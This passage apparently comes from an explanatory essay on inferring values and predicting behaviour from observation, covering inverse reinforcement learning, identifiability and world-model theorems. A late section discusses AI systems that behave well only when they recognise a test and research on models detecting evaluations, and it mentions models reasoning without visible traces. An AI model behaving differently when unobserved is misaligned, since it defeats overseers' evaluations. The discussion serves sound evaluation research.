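| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
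| Greedy: takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for any other act | She values each turn for its own sake and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for any other act | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |

The same trick works on sensible explanations. If a planner and a reward are compatible with the behaviour, we can reverse the reward and make the planner aim for the opposite of the reward it receives. The behaviour stays the same because the two reversals cancel. If Ana's behaviour fits someone who wants speed and pursues it well, it fits equally well someone who wants to be as slow as possible but always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

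Armstrong compares this with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Someone could claim that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment would count against the angels, but believing in them would do no harm, since the predictions are the same. A wrong claim about someone's preferences does harm when somebody acts on it. A machine that maximised the third reward in the table on Ana's behalf would do anything except what she does.

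### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists reject the angels because the theory without them is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, would also rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. "Apply the planner to the reward" is a short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
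2. Given the policy, a few more short instructions produce each degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, a program needs only to put a 1 on whatever the policy does and then search for the largest number. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. A pair that matches human judgements about someone's wants and mistakes contains further information, so it is more complex.

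They prove the first two steps, given an assumption about the programming language, and also prove that reversing both halves of a pair barely changes its complexity. They conjecture the third step and support it with examples. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of such a person has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes only what people pay. Deciding how much of each price reflects what the person wants and how much is a mistake takes extra choices, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, make those choices differently.

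The third step is weaker for an agent with few biases. If Ana always takes the quickest open road, "she loses one unit per minute and picks the best act" is a very short description of her policy, so simplicity favours neither the sensible explanation nor the degenerate ones.

The programming language matters because it determines which programs are short. A language could let the single character "0" stand for Ana's true planner and reward, while every other pair takes millions of characters. Changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which operations such as applying a planner, finding a maximum and changing a sign are short. In a published review of the draft submitted to NIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected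 that the draft's constant had no upper limit, which would make "among the simplest" a weak claim. The reviewer thought the central claim probably held, and later accepted the explanation for the assumption behind the third step.

I think the restriction is fair, because nobody could design the language with the convenient "0" without already knowing what Ana wants. People may have a mental vocabulary in which ordinary wants and mistakes are quick to describe, which would help explain why they so often agree about each other's motives. But the preference for simplicity would then only be applying an assumption already built into that vocabulary.

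Other measures of complexity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't count against the indifferent pair, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but it still allows a pair that treats Ana as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

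### What the pairs disagree about

The pairs agree about what Ana would do in any situation, but we think they disagree about what she would do if her *values* were different. This is our own reading and goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's text. A planner is a complete list of such conditionals, since it gives a policy for every reward function she might have had.

Suppose that on an ordinary morning we replace Ana's reward function but keep her planner the same. In one case, she cares only about the act of turning left. In the other, she cares only about reaching the café, which is on the long road to the right.

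| Explanation of Ana's actual behaviour | If she cared only about turning left | If she cared only about reaching the café |
|---|---|---|
| Wants speed, plans well | Left | Right |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Left | Left |
| Greedy planner, rewarded for what she does | Left | Either, since neither turn pays at once |
| Anti-greedy planner, punished for what she does | Right | Either, since neither turn costs anything at once |
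| Wants to be slow, plans backwards | Right | Left |

No two rows match. But closing a road or moving the café can't test these predictions, because such changes alter Ana's situation, not her values.

The neighbour could try to change what Ana wants, perhaps by giving her free coffee for a month. But what she does after that month is another entry in her policy, and the indifferent planner returns that entry like all the others. So if she started to turn right, the neighbour couldn't conclude that she had come to love coffee and was pursuing it. He would have to know that the coffee had altered her values and not just her habits, and he can't learn that from her turns.

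### Assuming something about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning ones about the planner or the reward that he can't derive from behaviour. They compare this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, so on this account they must already share such assumptions.

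If the neighbour makes the modest assumption that Ana's behaviour depends on what she wants and usually serves it, he can dismiss the worst cases, the indifferent and backward planners. He still has to decide which acts are mistakes. In a reply to Armstrong's essay, a reader imagined a machine that infers that someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it. Another machine might infer that someone who has never tried heroin really wants it, because they would seek it out after trying it, and so treat their abstinence as the mistake. Both machines could predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

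What an observer can learn about someone's values depends on exactly what he assumes about her planner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as Ana in her first weeks in a new town. Suppose the observer assumes that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss compared with always taking the best act shrinks towards zero. He can then learn which act is best for her by predicting that she prefers whatever she did last, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn how much better that act is than the others. A stronger assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule, with estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. If the observer also knows her rationality parameter and fixes the sum of the rewards, he can recover all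 of them from how often she takes each act.

### Modelling known biases

Psychologists know a good deal about how people depart from rationality, so an observer can build those findings into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome $d$ days away counts for

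$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

of its full value. With $k = 1$, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow only 55, so she takes the smaller one.

Evans and colleagues simulate agents that walk through a small town to find lunch. A "Naive" agent doesn't foresee its own changes of mind, so it takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "Sophisticated" agent expects the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who assumes that agents are rational apart from random slips struggles to explain either path. Evans and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one case, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. Their model gave a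 probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, while a model without the bias concluded that it preferred doughnuts.

They also showed 120 people earlier trips on which the agent had gone to the café, then asked them to explain the two paths. People rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation as the best explanations. As with the student and the food trucks, this shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. The model can infer only those biases that its designers included. Someone heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed might also take the Sophisticated agent's long route, and the model can include this explanation only because it allows for false beliefs.

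An agent's bias can even make its preferences easier to infer, provided the observer knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe an agent that must risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational agent stays away whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which it prefers, but an over-optimistic agent heads for the larger one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes a related point about people who must decide without full information. The more uncertain the decision, the easier it is to infer how they weigh one kind of error against another, and this can work even if they don't decide optimally.

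### When the model of the agent is wrong

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites a warning from Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that a mis-specified model, one that doesn't include the true process, can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. An observer who explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and a machine that acted on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

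A model that fits a person's past behaviour well may still be wrong about what she values. Suppose a musician practises scales for 99 days in order to play a concert on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she loves scales predicts her correctly on 99% of days. Another observer, who knows she is working towards the concert but is slightly wrong about how she prepares, could easily do worse.

Even the Boltzmann rule can mislead badly. Suppose Ana always turns left onto the quicker road, except on one morning in a thousand when she is distracted and turns right. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ per minute will calculate that the left turn is worth $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ minutes to her. He will get the same answer whether the long road takes ten extra minutes or an extra hour, because how often she is distracted doesn't depend on how much longer the road takes.

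Skalse and Abate argue that nobody will ever remove mis-specification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so we need to know how much of it an inference can tolerate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises several answers. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right optimal policies only if the real agent takes the best act more often than any other. The agent that prefers the café but usually eats doughnuts fails this condition. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when acts vary continuously, as steering does, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

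*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more reassuring result. If a reward close to the true one explains everything the demonstrator does, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator does. This covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. Within limits, it also covers an observer who misjudges how random her choices are, because that error only rescales the reward. The result is consistent with Hong and colleagues' because it assumes the error is small in reward, whereas the errors in their examples are large in reward and small only in behaviour, which is all an observer can check.

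### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn people's biases instead of having researchers specify them. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator on small grids with walls and rewards. Some were optimal, some gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged risks. The twelve included a version of each that chose by the Boltzmann rule. A neural network learned a planner, and the researchers then searched for the reward that best explained each demonstrator's behaviour. They scored the inferred reward by how much of the maximum true reward a machine would earn by planning with it.

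| How the network got its planner | Share of maximum reward, average over demonstrators | Correct predictions of the optimal demonstrator after the walls moved |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
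| Learned together with the rewards, from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version in the last row had no assumption linking behaviour to reward. It predicted the optimal demonstrator best, even in grids with new walls, but learned almost nothing about what any demonstrator valued. An engineer who chose among the five versions by testing their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring values.

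The two successful versions each made an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, either that demonstrators are nearly optimal or that the researcher knows what they want on some tasks. An exact planning program did better than the neural network for the optimal demonstrator. The reward inferred with it earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the version trained on known rewards. But for the demonstrator that chose by the Boltzmann rule, the reward inferred with the exact program earned only 8.7%, because the program assumed the wrong kind of agent.

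Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards they know. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum reward for every kind of demonstrator. It also worked on a simulated robot arm whose demonstrations were only gestures towards where an object should go. A controller trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

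Both projects supply the evidence that the degenerate pairs lack. The researchers gave the same kind of demonstrator many different rewards and recorded what it did with each, which directly tests what it would do if its values were different. They could do this with simulated demonstrators because they had written the rewards themselves. They could offer people money for reaching a target, but they would have to assume that the volunteers wanted the money and weren't, say, trying to finish early. Schwarzer and colleagues' method also needs people to behave the same way in training as in use, but someone may plan more carefully in an experiment than on the way to work.

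### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer might learn more from how an agent reaches its decisions. They return to Alice, the poker player who may want to win money from Bob or lose it to him, and write two programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in the paper's example hand, but anyone who reads the code can see that Alice is trying to win in the first and to lose in the second.

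This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a human brain has no labelled variables. But an observer who can identify the part that represents the agent's values can change it and see how the behaviour changes, which he couldn't do from outside. For example, an engineer could change the delivery robot's instruction from "take the shorter road" to "take the longer road" and watch it turn right. This would rule out the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward.

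Access to a robot's code wouldn't rule out an explanation that reverses both its values and its planning. Suppose the code calculates the length of each road and picks the shortest. The engineer can say that the robot prefers short roads and plans well, or that it prefers long roads and always does the opposite of what it wants. Both descriptions fit the code, before and after she edits it. To choose the first, she has to assume that an agent wants what its machinery works towards. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption about a robot, but it is less obvious for a smoker who is trying to quit.

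## Predicting and testing behaviour in new situations

An observer who can't decide whether a smoker really wants to quit may only need to know whether she will smoke at a party next week. An observer can fail to predict what an agent will do in new conditions even if he knows exactly what it wants and has watched it for as long as he likes. Prediction still looks easier than inferring values, because explanations that attribute different values to an agent often predict the same next action.

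Bellot and colleagues prove this for an AI system under assumptions that favour the observer. The system always takes the act with the highest expected utility according to its own world model, and the observer knows the utility and sees how much of it each act produced. The system is also "grounded", meaning that it correctly judges the effects of its acts in the environment where it is observed. It has tried every act there, so the observer can learn the same effects from the record.

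He can't see the world model, which is the structural causal model that the system acts as if it were using. If the system is grounded, its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each act under familiar conditions. The model may still be wrong about why those things follow, which matters once conditions change.

### What one environment leaves open

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable under a change if the observer can rule out at least one act because it would be worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the record. They call the system strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all acts but one. When there are only two acts, the definitions are equivalent.

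In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Doctors are considering a second drug that would bring every patient's blood pressure to the healthy level. The table shows which treatments would lead to recovery according to two possible world models, first in the record and then with the second drug.

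| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure already? | In the record | With the second drug, Model 1 | With the second drug, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Share who recover with A** | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
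| **Share who recover with B** | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the record exactly, so an AI using either one would give B on the ordinary ward. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, an AI with Model 1 would still give B, while an AI with Model 2 would switch to A. The observer could not determine which model the AI has from data on the ordinary ward alone, however much they collected.

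He can still work out the range of possible recovery rates. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already healthy. With B, all of them recover, and with A, half of them do. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. The recovery rate with the drug is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for B, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for A.

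In B's worst case, it is worse than A by 0.4 (0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4). In A's worst case, it is worse than B by 0.8 (0.2 − 1 = −0.8). The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other were better even in its own worst case. Both differences are negative, so he can't rule out either treatment. The record still narrows the possibilities, since without it both figures would be −1.

The main inequality in the paper generalises this comparison. The observer can rule out an act if and only if some alternative's lowest value consistent with the record is higher than the act's highest. Whether he can do so depends heavily on how often the new condition has already occurred. If the recovery rates among patients with healthy blood pressure stayed at 100% for B and 50% for A, the observer could rule out A once such patients made up more than two thirds of the record. If they made up 80%, for example,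 B would be worth at least 0.8 and A at most 0.6. If they made up less than half, he couldn't rule out either treatment, even if B had cured all of them and A none.

Predictions get worse when the observer knows less about the change. If he and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the AI's past behaviour rules out nothing. If they also know that 90% of patients at the new hospital will have the healthy level, but not what else has changed, the bounds for those patients become −0.55 for B and −1 for A.

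Bellot and colleagues also relax their other assumptions. If the AI's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total, the original bounds widen to about −0.55 and −0.88. The AI might also have learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the recovery the doctors measure. If patients who recover also count as healthy by the AI's standard at least 90% of the time, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two standards, both bounds fall to −1. An observer can get tighter bounds if he knows something about the causes, for instance that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery among patients who are alike in some recorded respect.

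An observer cannot infer some of the AI's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the environment where the observer watches it. Under one proposed test of fairness, a decision passes if it would have served a person equally well had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour can never establish either that an AI believes its decisions fail this test or that it believes they come close to passing, because any record of behaviour is consistent with a wide range of beliefs about how fair the decisions are.

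### Behaviour that reveals a world model

Some related theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an observer who knows an agent's utility can use the agent's choices to recover its whole causal model of whatever affects that utility. The agent must choose well under every "local" intervention and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others. The agent is told which intervention is in force but can't practise under it.

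The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose we tell the medical AI that each patient will get the second drug with probability $\alpha$, and will otherwise be treated as usual. On the ordinary ward, B is better by 0.2. Under Model 2, B is worse by 0.4 with the drug, so the AI is indifferent when

$$0.2\,(1-\alpha) = 0.4\,\alpha$$

which gives $\alpha = 1/3$. An observer who sees the AI switch from B to A at one third can solve the same equation for the unknown gap and get 0.4. Under Model 1, B is better with or without the drug, so the AI never switches, and he would need to mix in another condition that favours A. Richens and Everitt prove that enough measurements of this kind recover the entire model in almost all decision problems of the type they study, in which the agent's decision affects its utility but not the rest of the environment. If the agent chooses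 slightly less than optimally, the errors in the recovered model are small too.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a thermostat to show why robustness requires so much. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. To keep working after any such rewiring, a device would have to adjust its behaviour to what each part does.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent sees the whole environment, and can be told to reach one state after another or to achieve either of two goals. It doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An observer can then recover each transition probability $P$ from its choices with an error of at most

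$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Either-or goals make this possible. Suppose a robot must try a stiff door 50 times. Before starting, it has to choose one of two goals, either opening the door at most 20 times or opening it more than 20 times, and it succeeds if it meets the goal it chose. If it chooses "more than 20", it is acting as if the door opens on more than about 40% of attempts. Repeating the choice with other numbers in place of 20 narrows the estimate.

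For a door that opens half the time, the error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.11 if the robot has $\delta = 0.1$ and can handle goals of 51 steps. Even with $\delta = 0.9$, the error is at most 0.1 if the robot can handle 501 steps. But Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from an agent that is good only at goals for the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to more complicated settings.

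They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

These results don't conflict with those of Bellot and colleagues, because the observers start with different information. Richens and Everitt's observer already knows what the AI does when someone fixes blood pressure, and uses this to work out the AI's model. Bellot and colleagues' observer has only the record from the ordinary ward, and wants to predict from it what the AI will do when someone fixes blood pressure.

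The theorem about goals doesn't help him either. Models 1 and 2 give the same probability for each combination of blood pressure and recovery after each treatment, so an AI could pursue every goal on the ordinary ward equally well with either model. Richens and colleagues point out more generally that an agent can handle new goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but may need to know this to handle new environments.

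The theorems also assume competence. An observer who knew that the AI would choose well with the second drug, and knew which treatment then worked better, could predict its choice without knowing anything about its model. In practice, the observer would have to test for that competence, and a test covers only some of the possible interventions. The theorems don't separate beliefs from values either, because the observer must already know the goal.

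### Watching the agent in other environments

The most direct remedy is to change the environment and observe the agent again. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who can choose where each action leads. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on its state.

The experimenter begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. He pairs the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, and its choice shows which it values more. A single environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. He then compares each remaining state with gambles between the best and the worst, as Savage's observer did with Ana's tea.

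The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. By our count, about 21 environments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the range between the highest and the lowest. Even these experiments can't determine the reward's zero point or unit, or rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh simulate an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze, perhaps to study a mouse. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to one corner may also value another spot on the way. The experimenter can reveal this by moving the walls so that the corner is at least 11 steps away and the other spot at most 4. The mouse may then go to the nearer spot. In simulations with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of at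 least one location by more than 5.

Often the observer can't choose the environments at all and has to use whatever changes have already happened. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), give a condition under which two environments are enough, if the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule and has the same reward in both. In a single environment, the observer can't distinguish the true reward from one altered by shaping. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a false reward survives in both environments only if one potential produces it in the first and another produces the same reward in the second. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the potentials, this requires

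$$h_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} \tau_1(s' \mid s,a)\, h_1(s') \;=\; h_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s,a)\, h_2(s')$$

for every state $s$ and act $a$. If only constant potentials satisfy this, the observer can identify the reward up to an added constant. For example, Ana's choices before and after the turnings swap would distinguish a dislike of the long road from a preference for the office.

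Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. With $S$ states, there are $2S$ unknown numbers, one for each state in each of the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank $2S-1$, which leaves one degree of freedom. This held in all 100 of their trials with random environments of 18 states and 5 acts. An observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities needs some margin, because a small error can change the rank.

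Some rewards remain hidden no matter how many environments an observer uses. Suppose part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. Ana might enjoy every sunny day, but her enjoyment gives her no reason to take one road over the other, so her choices can't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable prevents the reward from being fully identified, however many agents are observed. This doesn't harm predictions as long as the variable stays beyond her control, but it would matter if someone offered Ana a job in a sunnier town.

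They also give a weaker condition for prediction. If watching the agent in a third environment would not narrow down the reward further, every reward that fits its behaviour in the first two predicts its behaviour in the third. They simulated agents crossing a grid in which a random wind pushed them off course. The reward was never identifiable. But after four agents in four different wind patterns, adding more agents did not narrow it down further, and the recovered reward gave the right behaviour in a new wind pattern.

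Results of this kind also help Bellot and colleagues' observer, who can get tighter bounds if the AI is grounded in several environments. But the reward has to stay the same across environments, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies if the observer doesn't know the agent's planner. Although a city can close a road for a week to see what drivers do, nobody can set up every environment of interest, such as a financial crash to see what savers do.

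### Asking what the agent would do

Asking people what they would do is easier than running an experiment, and it can cover situations that nobody could arrange. An observer can ask Ana what she would do if a coin decided the weather, or ask savers how they would react to a crash. Savage's method depends on such questions.

What people say they would do differs from what they do. Economists have measured the difference by asking some people what they would pay for something and making others actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) compared 28 such studies and found that the typical hypothetical figure was about 1.35 times the real one, with much larger gaps in some studies. An observer could divide every answer by 1.35, but because the gap varies between studies, this correction might be badly wrong for his question.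 He would need data on real choices in similar situations to find the right correction, and he asked the question because he had no such data.

People's answers can also contradict their behaviour. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused to serve them. Months later he wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and over 90% of those that replied said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the people who had served the couple, and LaPiere had asked about Chinese guests in general rather than two polite customers at the desk. Any hypothetical question has the same problem, because the person answering may imagine a different situation from the one they would face.

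Experimenters can give people a reason to answer honestly by asking about many choices and then carrying out one of them at random. This works well when the experimenter can deliver every option, so it doesn't extend to the choices that are hardest to observe. It also doesn't help when people don't know what they would do. Similarly, when a language model describes what it would do with access to a bank account, it is producing text in response to a question, and experimenters need to test separately whether that description matches what it does when it has access.

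### Running a copy

An observer can often find out what a program would do with a new input by running a copy of it, which leaves the original undisturbed. An engineer could test the delivery robot's software on other road lengths this way. Nobody can copy Ana, so the nearest substitutes are people who resemble her, or Ana herself on another day.

The copy has to receive everything the original would receive. This is easy for two road lengths, but an AI agent that browses the web and sends messages also responds to its stored notes, the websites it visits and the people who reply. A tester has to simulate all of these, so he needs conditionals about outcomes to test a conditional about behaviour. If his simulated customers are more patient than real ones, the agent may treat them differently from real customers. Testing one copy alone can also mislead if many copies will run together, as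 with the twenty robots that slowed each other down.

Testers also can't try every possible input. Suppose a tester runs a copy of the program on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and it never does anything harmful. He can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harm on inputs of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a million requests, that could still mean up to about 300 harmful acts. If people start using the program for something new, the figure no longer applies. Searching for inputs that cause trouble can find rare failures much faster than random sampling, but when a search finds nothing, the tester doesn't know whether there are no failures or the search missed them.

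Like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, a tester with a complete table of results still couldn't separate values from mistakes.

### Looking at internal states

An observer who can examine a system's internal activity may learn what it represents as well as what it does. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, because changing a pattern it ignored would not have affected its predictions.

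An agent's internal activity can reveal knowledge that never shows up in its behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have an accurate world model but plan so badly that nobody could recover the model from its choices. A researcher might still find the model by examining the agent's internal activity. But researchers often find such representations by training a second program, called a probe, to translate activity into facts about the world. When the probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the agent or the probe worked out those facts.

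Probes also have the problem of prediction. A researcher checks a probe on cases where she knows the right answer, then relies on it in cases where she doesn't. If the system represents things differently in new situations, the probe may fail there without any sign of failure. Even a correct reading of what a system represents now doesn't show how the system will use that information in conditions it hasn't met.

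The easiest internal evidence to read in a language model is the text it writes while working on a problem. Levine notes that investigators of the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face relied on transcripts in which AI agents reasoned about how to carry it out. He also warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

### Behaviour when nobody is watching

An observer can never watch what an agent does when it is unobserved. In Bellot and colleagues' inequality, "nobody is watching" can replace healthy blood pressure as the new condition. Its share of the record is zero by definition, so the record puts no limit on how much the agent expects from any act in that condition. The observer therefore has to assume something about how observation affects the agent.

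For many agents, the observer can safely assume that being watched has no effect. The delivery robot's program takes only two lengths as input, so it must do the same with or without an audience. Ana probably walks to work the same way whether or not her neighbour is at his window. Other agents act differently when they *believe* someone is watching. The observer can then learn a good deal by watching in secret, as a shop does when it sends an inspector dressed as a customer. He can also look for traces afterwards, such as money missing from a till, but not every act leaves one.

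Secret observation fails if the agent can tell it is being observed. Suppose an AI system behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise. If it recognises every test, it will get the same results as a system that always behaves well, so no number of tests can distinguish them. If it recognises 90% of tests, and its errors are independent, 30 tests have about a 96% chance of catching it behaving badly at least once. But the errors probably won't be independent. If all 30 tests share a giveaway, such as an invented company with an implausible name, the system may recognise every one of them.

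Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed AI models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Because the models were asked directly, the result doesn't show that they consider the possibility of a test without prompting, or that they behave differently when they suspect one.

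Testers can make a test harder for a system to recognise by building it from records of real use. They can also try to suppress whatever internal activity represents "this is a test" and see whether the behaviour changes, although this works only if they have found the right activity. Or they can make real use look more like a test, so that the system can never be sure it is unobserved. That may well lead it to behave better, but it won't show testers what the system would do if it were sure nobody was observing it.

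## Agency and intelligence as facts about what a system would do

The observers discussed so far have all assumed that they were observing an agent. Someone who meets an unfamiliar machine must first decide whether it is an agent, or whether it is intelligent. A record of what it did may not settle this, because something with no aims can do the right thing by accident or by rote. Many proposed tests therefore depend on what the system would do in other conditions. According to one well-known argument, even knowing everything the system would do would not be enough to show that it is intelligent.

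### A table of sensible replies

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass. People can type only so much in a test that lasts, say, an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. The machine searches this list for a conversation that begins exactly like the current one, and prints the next line.

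Block's machine would reply as sensibly as its programmers could, but it only looks things up. Block thought that it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

Seeing more replies wouldn't help the judge, because the machine has a sensible reply to anything he might type within the hour, including everything he didn't type. Its list of replies is its complete policy. If Block is right, a system's policy doesn't determine whether the system is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces its replies.

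Block's conclusion is about what intelligence is, and it doesn't make conversation poor evidence of intelligence. If the judge could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns would need about $10^{90}$ stored replies, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So a judge who has had an hour of sensible conversation with a real machine can be sure that it isn't using a complete list of replies. Block accepted that nobody could build his machine, because his argument required only that it be conceivable.

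His argument also covers only dispositions to answer messages. (A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck.) If an engineer edits one line of the list so that the machine puts Paris in Spain in one conversation, its replies in all other conversations stay the same. A person who came to believe that Paris was in Spain would also give different answers about trains, maps and holidays. The machine and the person differ in what they would do if something inside them changed, and a theory of intelligence could appeal to that difference, although a judge at a keyboard can't test it.

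### Intelligence as a sum over environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by performance alone, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They collected and examined more than 70 other definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their formal version, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives an agent with policy $\pi$ the score

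$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

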